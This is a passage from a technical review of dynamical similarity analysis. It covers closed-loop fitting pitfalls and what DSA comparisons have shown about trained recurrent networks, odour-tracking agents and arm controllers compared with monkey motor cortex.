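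By the same formula, noise can make one of the two controllers from the start of this section look like the other. Suppose that we record the controller with a = 1.1 and b = 1 while its observation varies independently, but our copy of the observation contains noise as large as that independent variation. The regression then estimates a as 0.8 and b as 0.5, the other controller's values, so an unstable controller appears stable. This happens even though the variance of the true input is about 1.5 times that of the noise, a level at which the synthetic distances were still fairly accurate. Researchers who study artificial controllers can avoid this mistake by saving the exact observations.

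### Conditions for use

The stacked inputs must vary in as many independent directions as the fit requires, a condition called persistent excitation. A constant observation does not meet this condition, nor does a single sine wave if the stack has three or more values, because the first two values of the sine wave determine the rest. The hidden state must also vary in all the directions that matter.

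**Additive effects.** The model adds the effect of the input to that of the state, but the gates in GRUs and LSTMs multiply them. Suppose a unit follows h(t+1) = o(t)h(t), where o(t) switches at random between 0.5 and 1. If h averages zero, the additive fit gives a = 0.75 for the state and b = 0 for the input, so the input appears to have no effect although it determines how quickly the unit's activity decays. *BRAID* avoids this restriction by allowing every part of the model to be nonlinear.

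Huang and colleagues note that separating A and B can be impossible if the input is a linear function of the state or is synchronised with it. They say nonlinear feedback is acceptable as long as the input and state are not collinear. But the fit uses an expanded state, and feedback that is nonlinear in the original state can be linear in the expanded one. This happens, for example, if the environment returns −h³ and the expanded state includes h³. Adding delays has a similar effect. If 40 past hidden states are enough to locate a robot, they may also predict what its camera shows.

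Closed-loop controllers often come close to breaking the last condition, because their observations depend on their own past actions. *Generalizing Koopman Theory to Allow for Inputs and Control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2018) shows that in the extreme case, where the observation depends only on the controller's present state, the Koopman operator with inputs reduces to the operator of a system without inputs. The input can also include actions directly, as in the reinforcement-learning study that used plain DMDc. Its input included each network's previous action, which the policy computes from an earlier hidden state.

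A simple check is to predict the observations from the embedded hidden states with a linear model. If the model explains a share R² of an observation's variance, the variance of that observation's estimated effect is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if the hidden states could not linearly predict the observation. When R² is 0.99, the researcher needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision.

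The subspace method also has a problem with feedback. Its second step removes everything that future inputs can explain, but in a closed loop the future inputs partly depend on the present state. In the one-unit example without independent variation, this step would remove the state entirely. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) states that N4SID and similar algorithms give biased estimates from closed-loop data, because feedback makes the inputs correlate with the noise. Later versions reduce this bias. Huang and colleagues mention such methods but describe the standard algorithm.

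### Remedies for closed loops

The most direct remedy is to add a known random signal c(t) to the observations. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses such a signal as an instrumental variable, meaning that it relies only on the part of the input that varies with c(t). For the one-unit controller, a fresh random c(t) at each step gives

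b = average of h(t+1)c(t) ÷ average of o(t)c(t).

This also works when the recorded observation is noisy, provided the noise is unrelated to c(t), so it would recover b = 1 where ordinary regression gave 0.5. According to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), the bias in closed-loop fits tends to be small when feedback contributes little to the input. A strong signal helps keep feedback's share of the input small, but may push the controller into states it would never normally visit.

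Engineers can also use what they know about one half of the loop to model the other. *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* (Dahdah and Forbes, 2023) fits a model of the whole loop and uses the known controller to extract a model of the machine it controls. Dahdah and Forbes tested this on a simulated oscillator and a real inverted pendulum. For DSA the roles are reversed, because the simulated environment is known but the controller's dynamics are not. An outside signal is still necessary, since knowing that the environment returns −0.6h(t) gives only a − 0.6b = 0.5, one equation for two unknowns.

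Replaying recorded observations breaks the feedback loop, but it doesn't always separate the hidden state from the input. If the controller with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 receives its own recorded observations and starts from the same state, it repeats the original run exactly. If it starts from a different hidden state, the difference between the two runs shrinks by 20% per step, which reveals a.

For an artificial controller, researchers can also run the update rule f directly. They can pair recorded hidden states with observations from other moments, compute the next state for each pair and fit A and B to the results. Shuffling removes the correlation between state and observation without changing the range of either. The method only produces single steps, so it can't provide the sequence of states that a delay embedding needs. Some pairs may also be ones the controller would never encounter.

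## How similar trained networks are across seeds and architectures

Networks trained on fixed tasks give the best-controlled evidence on how much seeds and architectures matter. The experimenter chooses the inputs, so every network can receive the same sequences, and any difference between two recordings comes from the networks. In reinforcement learning, a new seed also changes the training data, because the agent encounters different situations.

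The drawback of this control is that basic DSA counts the effect of the shared inputs as part of the dynamics. The four DSA studies below all use basic DSA, so their distances may understate how much the networks' intrinsic dynamics differ.

### Dynamical degeneracy

Biologists call a system degenerate if structurally different versions of it can do the same job. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this idea to 3,400 vanilla recurrent networks, with 50 seeds per condition. They define dynamical degeneracy as the average DSA distance over all pairs of networks in a condition:

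D = [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ d(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), summed over i < j

Here Aᵢ is the fitted operator of network i and d is the Frobenius distance after the best rotation or reflection. With 50 networks, the sum has 1,225 terms.

The mean pairwise distance, D, doesn't show whether networks form distinct groups. If 45 networks share one solution and 5 share another, with distances of 0.1 within each group and 1 between them, D is 0.27, the same as for a population in which every pair is 0.27 apart.

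Each network learned one of four tasks. The flip-flop and sine-wave tasks resemble those in the 2019 experiment. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and indicates which was larger. In path integration, it receives a speed and a direction at each step and tracks its position in an arena.

Training stopped three epochs after a network reached a fixed error for its task, such as 0.001 for the flip-flop task, so networks trained on the same task had closely matched performance. Within each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 1% to 18% of its mean. This variation did not follow the trends in degeneracy.

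The team also measured degeneracy in behaviour and in weights. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' losses. This measure doesn't distinguish between two networks that fail by the same amount in opposite directions. For weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and calculated the Frobenius distance between the recurrent weight matrices.

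They varied four factors, with these effects on degeneracy:

| Increase in | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The effects of complexity and size had the same direction in all four tasks. The main text shows the magnitudes of these effects only in graphs. They would be hard to compare across tasks anyway, because the team held the DSA settings constant only within each task.

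### What makes networks converge

Huang, Singh and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels, moving path integration from two dimensions to three, and lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination. In one version of delayed discrimination, the network also had to report the size of the difference between the pulses, which produced extra line attractors. Every change made the networks' dynamics more alike. The team takes this as support for Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions.

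Using the same DSA settings throughout may account for part of the effect. Suppose a rank-10 operator uses one pattern for each bit the network must remember, and all networks agree on those patterns. Going from two bits to eight then reduces the number of remaining patterns from eight to two. If each remaining pattern adds the same amount to the squared distance, the distance halves, though the networks may still differ just as much in patterns the fit leaves out. Repeating the comparison at several ranks would show whether this matters.

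Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. A "lazy" network keeps most of its random initial features and learns mainly to combine them. The team controlled this with a parameter γ, which appears in the output rule

output = W φ(h) / (γN),

where N is the number of units, W holds the output weights and φ is tanh. With a large γ, the hidden activity has to change more to produce the same output. Networks with a large γ moved further from their initial weights and ended with more similar dynamics, while lazy networks kept more of the differences between their random starting points.

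The standard deviation of the loss across the same networks grew when the trials became longer. Their average loss also rose, which the team attributes to overfitting, and the wider spread may partly reflect this rise because a standard deviation tends to grow with the mean. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer shared behaviour from a small DSA distance. The distance is computed from activity on trials like those in training, and networks with similar dynamics on those trials can still respond differently to new ones.

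The team compared widths of 64, 128 and 256 units with γ fixed at 1, and tried 12 further sizes between 32 and 512 on the three-bit flip-flop task. Larger networks had more similar dynamics, but only when feature learning was held constant. Widening an ordinary network also tends to make its learning lazier, which can make the dynamics less similar. A difference in dynamics between a small GRU and a large LSTM could therefore be due to their sizes.

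The fall in weight degeneracy with size is less convincing, because the measure falls with width even in untrained networks. To compare sizes, the team divided the distance between two networks' weights by the number of parameters. With ordinary random initial weights, that distance grows as the square root of the width, but the number of parameters grows as the square of the width. The normalised distance therefore falls by a factor of about eight between 64 and 256 units before any training. The size experiments scaled the weights differently, but the measure still falls with width in untrained networks under that scaling.

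The team regularised the networks by penalising either the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero, or the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which leaves it with a few dominant patterns. Both penalties reduced degeneracy at all three levels. The team tested them mainly on delayed discrimination and found similar effects on the other tasks.

### Different geometry without different dynamics

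Huang, Singh and colleagues also compared the networks with SVCCA and found that the four factors did not constrain the geometry of activity the way they constrained the dynamics. The two results can differ partly because SVCCA requires two networks to represent the same thing at the same time step, while DSA tests only whether their activity changes by the same rule.

SVCCA and DSA can give different results for two networks that remember the same three independent bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1. Suppose each network has one direction of activity for each bit and a fourth for a product of two bits, b₁b₂ in the first network and b₂b₃ in the second. The products are uncorrelated with each other and with the single bits, so the canonical correlations are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and SVCCA gives an average of 0.75. But if all three bits change equally often, both products persist for equally long.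 Swapping the labels of b₁ and b₃ then turns one network's activity into a statistical copy of the other's, so the DSA distance is 0 for any number of delays.

A training change that added more of these optional directions would reduce the SVCCA score without affecting DSA. Whether the networks count as different depends on whether it matters which product a network stores. It might matter for a controller, because the action rule can only use what the hidden state contains.

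### Reusing the dynamics of simpler tasks

Laura Driscoll and colleagues found in 2024 that recurrent networks learn a compound task by combining the dynamics of its component tasks. Guilhot and colleagues used this finding to test whether DSA can detect when dynamics are reused. In their compound task, a network received two noisy signals and, after a delay, reported which was weaker on average. The three component tasks were reporting the stronger signal, reporting the weaker signal, and reporting the stronger signal after a delay.

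The reference networks trained only on the compound task, with all weights free to change. Other groups first trained on some or all of the task's components, then on the compound task with every weight frozen except the input weights. Networks pretrained on all the components should therefore be closest to the reference networks, followed by partly pretrained networks and then untrained ones.

The median DSA distance from the fully pretrained group was 0.271 to the reference networks, 0.341 to the partly pretrained networks and 0.600 to the untrained ones. CKA and Procrustes analysis did not separate the groups.

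The ordering is less certain within each architecture. The team pooled leaky vanilla networks and leaky GRUs, in which each unit keeps part of its previous state at every step. When they analysed the two types separately, fully and partially pretrained networks differed significantly among GRUs (p = 0.046) but not among vanilla networks (p = 0.22). Untrained and fully pretrained networks still differed clearly in both types.

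As the reference networks learned the compound task, their dynamics moved towards those of the fully pretrained networks and away from those of the untrained ones. DSA distinguished no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap between two training histories, but not different amounts of partial overlap, so it did not show a steady progression with the number of components learned. CKA and Procrustes showed a similar pattern in this analysis, so the geometric measures did retain some information about training.

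Guilhot and colleagues compared the distances between networks with their differences in accuracy. Larger DSA distances went with larger accuracy differences, a relationship that explained about 12% of the variance, while CKA and Procrustes distances showed weak relationships in the opposite direction. Accuracy is a coarse measure of computation. The analysis also included networks at all stages of training, so part of the DSA relationship may reflect the difference between networks that had learned the task and those that had not.

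Two choices limit what DSA could detect here. The team recorded only the 200 steps in which the signals were present, omitting the delay in which the network has to hold its decision. Their delay embedding also reached back 192 steps, so each trial supplied only eight stacks of values. They chose these DSA settings on simulated Lorenz systems, where DSA did slightly better than the other measures, but this is weak evidence for an advantage because they used the same test to tune DSA.

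### Mamba and transformers

Guilhot and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mamba, a state-space model, and trained 64 networks per condition. The Mamba networks learned the compound task 2.7 times faster than the recurrent networks, but their dynamics did not follow the predicted order.

The table gives p-values from comparing each group's distances to the reference networks with those of the fully pretrained group. A small value means that the two groups differed.

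| Group | DSA, recurrent | CKA, recurrent | DSA, Mamba | CKA, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Only input weights trained | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.92 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Partial pretraining | 0.016 | 0.92 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Full pretraining, then all weights trained | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Under DSA, untrained Mamba models were about as close to the reference models as fully pretrained ones. Partly pretrained models were closer than fully pretrained ones, contrary to the prediction. Only the models that had to learn the task entirely through their input weights were markedly farther away.

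The team suggests that Mamba works like a reservoir on these tasks, a network whose recurrent part stays random and varied while a later layer learns to read the answer from it. This would explain why the models that could train only their input weights differed, since they had to change the activity itself. The team describes the analysis as exploratory.

The CKA results make this interpretation less certain. CKA and Procrustes both clearly separated untrained from pretrained Mamba models, so pretraining had changed the activity. Either it changed the geometry but not the dynamics, or it changed the dynamics in a way that DSA did not detect. DSA could miss such a change because the coefficients of Mamba's update depend on the input, while basic DSA fits one fixed matrix to the whole recording. The two experiments also differed in hidden size as well as architecture, with sizes of 8 or 16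 for the Mamba models and 128 or 256 for the recurrent networks.

Transformers pose another difficulty because they look back at earlier inputs at every step instead of carrying forward a fixed-size hidden state. In their picture-matching study, Bai and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer and three kinds of recurrent network. They compared the behaviour of all five but applied DSA only to the LSTMs.

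### One arithmetic task, several solutions

Other tasks allow clearly different solutions. In *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (2025), networks received three brief pulses, each representing 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether the sum was divisible by 3.

Some networks solved this with a phase code, which stores information in the timing of an oscillation. Their activity followed a limit cycle, and each pulse moved it forwards or backwards along the cycle by an amount that depended on the number but hardly on when the pulse arrived. In an idealised version, a 1 advances the oscillation by a third of a cycle and a 2 by two thirds. The inputs 1, 2 and 0 then add up to one full cycle, so the oscillation ends where it would have been without any pulses, while 1, 1 and 0 leave it two thirds of a cycle ahead.

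Other networks moved between fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. Another had a fast oscillation that ended in nine clusters of states instead of three. A network that moves along a line has to count, while a phase-code network only keeps the remainder, so the two might respond differently to a longer list of numbers, although the study did not test this.

The study used DSA to map 90 networks, and the phase code occupied a distinct region of the map. The networks covered 18 combinations of activation function, noise level and time constant, with five seeds for each. Their variety therefore does not show that changing the seed alone leads to a different solution.

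The time constants also affect the distances directly. With steps of 20 milliseconds, a unit with a time constant of 20 milliseconds keeps none of its previous state through its own decay rule, while one with a time constant of 40 milliseconds keeps half and one with 200 milliseconds keeps 90%. Fitted operators could therefore differ even if two networks used the same strategy. Close inspection of individual networks found different arrangements of fixed points and cycles, which is stronger evidence for distinct solutions than the map.

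Two other studies found varied solutions without relying on different time constants in this way. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traced a two-neuron network's solution to its initial connections. Larger networks in the same study fell into a handful of types, and testing how they extrapolated beyond the training data revealed differences that were otherwise hidden. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained with the same task and loss function produced rhythms through different internal structures. Only some features recurred in most runs, so analyzing one network could not show which of its features were typical.

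### Pictures and symbols

Bai and colleagues asked whether networks trained on symbolic codes learn the same dynamics as networks trained on pictures. They trained six seeds of each type on 43 matching tasks and compared them on 12. In one experiment, they froze the recurrent weights of symbol-trained LSTMs and trained new input and output layers on pictures.

The hybrids behaved like networks trained on pictures from the start. The correlation between the model's responses and people's responses to the same trials was 0.446 for the hybrids and 0.452 for the picture-trained networks, but only 0.274 when the frozen recurrent weights were random.

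The DSA distances agreed with this result in 8 of 11 configurations, where the hybrids were no further from the picture-trained networks than those networks were from each other. The new input layer's output remained further from that of the picture-trained networks in 9 of the 11, so the input layer alone does not explain the similarity. When the team froze the output layer as well as the recurrent weights, the hybrids' dynamics fell outside the seed-to-seed range in every configuration, and the correlation with people's responses dropped to 0.258.

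Although symbol-trained recurrent weights work well with pictures, the reverse exchange was less successful. In all 11 configurations, when picture-trained recurrent weights were given symbols, their dynamics differed from those of the symbol-trained networks by more than a change of seed would explain. At the default settings the average distance was 0.300, compared with 0.350 for random recurrent weights.

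A distance within the seed-to-seed range also does not show that the dynamics are the same. The team tested whether the distances were significantly above that range across the 12 tasks, and they describe a negative result as a failure to find a difference. A direct test of equivalence would set the largest negligible difference in advance, then check whether the confidence interval lies below it. The hybrids were also more accurate on pictures than the picture-trained networks, so performance was not matched.

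### Variation between seeds and between architectures

Huang, Singh and colleagues isolate variation between seeds, but they used only one architecture. Guilhot and colleagues used two types of recurrent network, but each of the 72 networks per condition had a different combination of architecture, activation function, size, learning rate and batch size. They compared networks across training histories only when these settings matched. They found that training history has similar effects in both types of network, but they did not measure the distance between a GRU and a vanilla network, or between two seeds.

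The modular-arithmetic networks could be used to separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the settings that the study varied. The 90 networks form 4,005 pairs, and 180 of these differ only in seed. If the average distance within these 180 pairs is nearly as large as within the other 3,825, the seed accounts for most of the variation, and if it is much smaller, the settings account for most of it.

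Comparing architectures also requires choosing a measure of network size. An LSTM has four recurrent weight matrices and a vanilla network has one, so an LSTM with the same number of units has four times as many recurrent weights. Bai and colleagues gave their vanilla networks 256 units and their LSTMs 128, so that both had 65,536 recurrent weights. The fitted operators may differ because the LSTMs have half as many hidden units. Training each architecture at several sizes would show whether the difference between architectures is larger than the effect of size.

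The best DSA evidence so far for similarity across architectures comes from 240 flip-flop networks. The distances between them were small, which is consistent with the fixed points found in 2019. Networks trained on modular arithmetic show that even simple tasks can have more varied solutions. In either case, individual weights are a poor guide to how similar the dynamics are, since harder tasks made networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

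Networks trained from different seeds can also agree because the training method favours certain solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another and penalising each new network if a linear model could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but without the fixed points and slowly changing states that ordinary training produces. They held information in activity that kept changing over time, and some performed better than ordinary networks on difficult trials unlike those in training. Because ordinary training missed these solutions, even close agreement among 50 seeds does not show that a task has only one solution.

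## What comparisons of acting controllers have found

If successful controllers have similar dynamics, they may have learned similar rules. The similarity may also arise because their success led to similar inputs, since controllers influence their own inputs.

### Odour-tracking agents

Huang and colleagues compared simulated flies that search for the source of an odour in a two-dimensional arena. The source releases puffs that are carried by the wind, which sometimes changes direction during a trial. Each fly is a vanilla recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. At every step it receives the two components of the wind relative to its own heading and the odour concentration at its location, then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move forward. The fly has to respond to each puff it detects and remember it until it detects the next.

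The team trained 15 agents independently and tested each on 200 episodes. The five best found the source in 20% to 65% of episodes, and the five worst never found it. The team compared these ten agents using InputDSA with 40 delays and a rank of 50. InputDSA estimates intrinsic and input-driven dynamics separately.

The input-driven dynamics of the successful agents were significantly more similar to each other than those of the failed agents were, and the two groups were clearly separate. The intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly between the groups, though a comparison of five agents with five others can easily miss a moderate difference. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that high-performing networks are dynamically similar to one another and low-performing ones are more diverse, but the detailed result supports this only for the input-driven dynamics.

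The intrinsic result also depends on how the model is fitted. When the team used plain DMDc instead of the subspace fit, they found similar structure in the input-driven dynamics but not in the intrinsic dynamics. They saw a similar disagreement in their rat recordings and attributed it to unrecorded neurons. That explanation is less convincing for artificial flies, because researchers can record every hidden unit.

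To find out how the groups differed, the team computed the singular values of B, the matrix that describes how the input enters the hidden state. The values fell off more slowly in the successful agents. For example, suppose two agents each have two hidden units and receive wind w and odour o. In the first agent, the wind changes unit 1 by w and the odour changes unit 2 by 0.8o. In the second, both inputs act on unit 1, which changes by w + 0.8o. The singular values of B are 1 and 0.8 for the first agent and 1.28 and 0 for the second. The inputs are equally strong in both agents, but in the second, wind and odour change the state in the same direction, so the immediate response doesn't distinguish them.

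Huang and colleagues interpret the slower decay to mean that inputs act directly on more dimensions of the successful agents' hidden state, instead of reaching them through other dimensions. However, with three input signals, B can have more than three nonzero singular values only if the fit also includes past inputs, and some of the extra directions may then reflect the same signal at different times.

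### Ten agents chosen by outcome

With only five agents in a group, a high average distance among the failures could come from one unusual agent. If four of them are all 0.2 apart and the fifth is 1 away from each of the others, the average is 0.52.

Leaving out the middle five agents makes the groups easier to tell apart, but hides whether similarity increases gradually with success or appears only above some threshold. Even within the successful group, the best agent finds the source more than three times as often as the weakest. Including all 15 agents would give 105 pairs, and a permutation test could then show whether distances shrink as both agents' success rates rise.

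The team also measured the distances every 20 gradient updates during training. They report that input-driven dynamics became less similar within each group, but that the successful agents ultimately converged on a more consistent set while the failed agents diverged. They compare this to the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. The successful agents may have converged only relative to the failed ones. For example, if the average distance rose from 0.1 to 0.3 among successful agents and from 0.1 to 0.6 among failed ones, the successful agents would be more alike than the failed ones but less alike than when they started.

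### How experience affects the fitted input matrix

The failed agents may look diverse because they rarely smelled anything. Suppose the odour is either present or absent, independently of the hidden state and the wind. If one agent smells it in 25% of time steps and another in 1%, the standard error of the odour's estimated effect is about four times as large for the second agent. Even if all the failed agents responded to odour in the same way, these errors would make their fitted B matrices differ.

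Experience can also change the fitted effect itself, because InputDSA fits a linear model to a network that responds nonlinearly. Suppose that a unit's response to an odour of concentration o is tanh(o), and that the odour is either absent or has concentration c. The best linear coefficient is then

b = tanh(c) / c.

An agent that only reaches the thin edge of the plume, with c = 0.2, has b = 0.99, while one that gets close to the source, with c = 3, has b = 0.33. Their networks are identical, but their fitted input effects differ by a factor of three. Agents that regularly reach the source would therefore resemble each other and differ from those that don't, even if all of them had learned the same response.

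The difference in B could be partly a result of success, and replaying the same sequence of wind and odour to all ten agents would help to measure how much. The odour-tracking result isn't necessarily an artefact, though, because successful agents presumably respond to wind and odour in more useful ways, or they wouldn't find the source.

### Arm controllers and monkey motor cortex

Some studies compare controllers with animals. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (2025), Codol, Krishna and colleagues trained recurrent networks to control a biomechanical model of a primate arm. They trained some networks with supervised learning, which corrects errors relative to a specified target, and others with reinforcement learning, which uses only a reward. They then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys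 making the same movements.

The conference abstract reports that the networks trained by reinforcement learning "best matched" the monkeys in both geometry and dynamics. The abstract of the revised preprint of *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* makes the stronger claim that only these networks matched. The earlier wording is safer, because DSA can rank the networks but provides no cutoff for a match.

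DSA is relevant only to the dynamical part of the comparison with monkeys. The team compared geometry using canonical correlations and also studied the networks' dynamics directly. In the supervised networks, nearly all the eigenvalues around the fixed points were below 1, so small disturbances to the hidden state died out. The reinforcement-learning networks had many eigenvalues close to 1. After ten steps, 35% of a disturbance remains in a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9, compared with 90% in one with an eigenvalue of 0.99. The team describes the reinforcement-learning networks as operating at the "edge of chaos", where disturbances neither grow nor shrink much.

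The experimenters also perturbed the movement. The monkeys and the reinforcement-learning networks adapted quickly and in similar ways, but the supervised networks did not. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the settings of any similarity measure. It supports the claim that the monkeys and the reinforcement-learning networks share a capacity to adapt, though their dynamics may still differ.

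The main difficulty is that the two training methods differ in more than the teaching signal. Reinforcement learning usually involves trying random actions, so a network experiences more varied arm positions and recovers from more mistakes. Supervised training with equally varied and disturbed movements would show whether the reward itself matters. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced a richer range of dynamics than supervised learning. They used a decision task, so the training method can affect the dynamics even when the network has no body to control.

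### Pretrained arm controllers

A monkey in a reaching experiment already knows how to reach, while most model networks start from random weights. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a network similar experience makes its activity more like a monkey's.

The controller has 100 recurrent units and drives a simulated two-joint arm with six muscles. It receives the hand's position, the length and speed of each muscle, and 12 numbers from a separate feedforward task network, which processes the target position and the signal to start moving. All training was supervised.

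In pretraining, the team trained every weight on reaches between points on a grid, which was dense (25 points), moderate (15) or sparse (8). To adapt a pretrained network to a new task, they froze the recurrent network and trained only the task network. They compared these networks with others trained directly on each task.

In the centre-out task, the hand moves from a central point to one of eight surrounding targets. The pretrained networks could do this without further training. In the random-target task, a new target appears each time the hand reaches the last one. In the double-reach task, two targets appear together and the hand must visit them in order. The table gives DSA distances from the monkey recordings, each divided by the sum of the two operators' norms.

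| Task | Monkey recordings | Pretrained networks | Networks trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-out | 10 sessions from two monkeys | 0.032 to 0.052 | 0.076 on average |
| Random-target | 1 session, 61 units | 0.055 to 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Double-reach | 1 dataset, 118 units | 0.067 to 0.100 | 0.025 and 0.049 |

Pretraining brought the networks closer to the monkeys on the first two tasks but left them further away on the third.

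On the random-target task, the pretrained networks scored 0.055 with the dense grid (95% bootstrap interval 0.054 to 0.056), 0.060 with the moderate grid (0.059 to 0.061) and 0.071 with the sparse grid (0.070 to 0.072). The network trained directly scored 0.101 (0.101 to 0.102). The intervals do not overlap, but it is unclear what they measure. The results table attributes them to 10 seeds, while the methods section describes resampling recording sessions, and this task had only one session.

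An interval of ±0.001 from 10 values implies a standard deviation of about 0.002. If each seed is a separately trained network, training was remarkably repeatable. If the seeds affect only the analysis, the intervals don't measure variation from retraining. In either case, the intervals can't show how much the scores would change with another monkey or another day. With only one session, there is also no session-to-session distance to compare with the 0.046 difference between the best pretrained network and the one trained directly.

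**Agreement with geometry.** Bu and colleagues also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the correlation step of SVCCA. They computed ten correlations for each comparison and summarised them by the area under their curve, where a larger area means greater similarity. The centre-out results were:

| Compared with | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey recordings | 7.40 | 7.27 |
| Pretrained, dense grid | 7.54 | 7.15 |
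| Pretrained, moderate grid | 7.46 | 7.13 |
| Pretrained, sparse grid | 7.06 | 6.64 |
| Trained on 12 centre-out variants | 6.92 | 6.46 |
| Trained on one centre-out task | 6.24 | 5.85 |

The pretrained networks were closer to the monkeys under both CCA and DSA, and the dense grid ranked first. All the networks scored about equally well on the three strongest CCA correlations and differed from the fourth onwards. Direct training was better for the double reach under both measures. The team relied on DSA for random targets because the monkeys' trials varied too much to average. The random-target result therefore has the least support from other measures, although its intervals are the narrowest.

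To explain the reversal, Bu and colleagues suggest that the brain plans a double reach as a single unit, so skill at single reaches doesn't provide the right dynamics. As a further test, they froze the recurrent networks trained on double reaches and adapted them to the centre-out task. These networks' distances from the monkeys were 0.076 to 0.092, among the worst for that task.

A simpler explanation is that the recurrent weights were frozen. The network has to switch from the first target to the second without a new instruction. Pretraining never required this kind of switch, and the task network can't make it for the recurrent network because it has no memory. Direct training, by contrast, could change the recurrent weights. Continuing to train all the weights of the pretrained networks would show whether the poor match comes from pretraining or from freezing.

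"Dense" refers to the number of points in the training grid, so the dense grid's advantage is a result about the variety of reaches a network practised, although the paper also links it to denser recurrent connectivity.

The comparison has several confounds. Pretraining added 20,000 batches of practice to the 5,000 listed for the random-target task. It also rewarded networks for following a smooth, ideal path, which the loss listed for the random-target task does not. The pretrained networks may therefore have moved more like monkeys, which would make their sensory feedback more like a monkey's too. The networks also reached for three targets in a row, while the team selected monkey trials with four reaches.

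### Whether successful controllers converge

The best evidence that successful controllers converge comes from the odour-tracking agents, but it covers only their input-driven dynamics. Learning the same task doesn't guarantee similar dynamics. All the arm controllers in the random-target comparison learned the task, yet the dynamics of the directly trained networks were nearly twice as far from the monkey's as those of the networks pretrained on the dense grid.

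A lower limit on the distance between these two kinds of network follows from the triangle inequality, which this version of the DSA distance also obeys:

d(pretrained, direct) ≥ 0.101 − 0.055 = 0.046

They are therefore at least 0.046 apart on average, almost as far as the pretrained networks are from the monkey. This bound assumes that the alignment search found the true minimum each time and that the fits used the same rank. The real distance could be much larger, because two networks can differ from the monkey in different ways.

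In the study by Codol and colleagues, too, both training methods produced networks that could move the arm, but the networks' dynamics differed between the two methods. Networks may therefore converge only when they have the same architecture, training method and range of practice. The odour-tracking agents shared all three and differed only through randomness in training, so they don't show what would happen with another architecture or algorithm.

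Convergence also depends on how strictly success is defined. Two arm controllers may reach a target equally well in normal conditions but differ when something disturbs the arm, as the supervised and reinforcement-learning networks did. If success also required coping with disturbances, the supervised networks would not qualify, and the remaining ones might look more alike.

### Similar behaviour, similar inputs

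Similar behaviour can make different networks look the same. Suppose that two one-unit controllers take part in the same rhythmic movement, which gives both the same oscillating feedback:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + o(t), with o(t) = cos(30° × t)

One controller has a = 0.2 and the other has a = 0.9. Once the starting state has faded, both hidden states oscillate at 30 degrees per step. Their amplitudes are 1.2 and 2.0, respectively, but the singular value decomposition removes this difference by rescaling. A rank-2 fit with delays gives a rotation of 30 degrees per step for both, so their DSA distance is 0. Yet if the feedback stopped, the first controller would lose 80% of its activity per step and the second only 10%.

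A similar problem arises in models of reaching. Activity in motor cortex tends to rotate during a reach, which many researchers attribute to connections within the cortex. But networks that control a simulated arm with sensory feedback can show rotating activity even without recurrent connections, and the feedback signals rotate as well. A network's activity could therefore match a monkey's largely because of the arm. This is a particular concern for the comparison by Codol and colleagues, where the similarity depended critically on matching the limb's biomechanics. That may be because controlling a realistic arm requires brain-like dynamics, or just because the arm returns brain-like feedback.

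Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) found in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* that neural dynamics are similar across different animals. We would expect this if animals solve the same task in the same way, but also if similar movements produce similar signals from the body.

Behaviour is unlikely to fully explain these distances, however. In the centre-out task, Bu and colleagues list the same loss weights for pretraining and for direct training, so both kinds of network learned to follow the same ideal movements. The directly trained networks were still further from the monkeys under both DSA and CCA, although they should have been about as close as the pretrained ones if behaviour alone determined the distances. The result would be stronger with a check that both kinds of network produced movements equally similar to the monkeys', particularly because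 the sparse-grid networks, which made larger errors on their training task, also had the largest DSA distances among the pretrained networks.

A direct check is to run DSA on the observations alone, which Huang and colleagues mention as a way to compare input dynamics. If the observations group the agents the same way the hidden states do, the grouping may not require the networks to be similar. If agents with very similar observations still fall into separate groups based on their hidden states, the networks must differ. Researchers can also compare pairs of controllers that make nearly identical movements but were trained differently.

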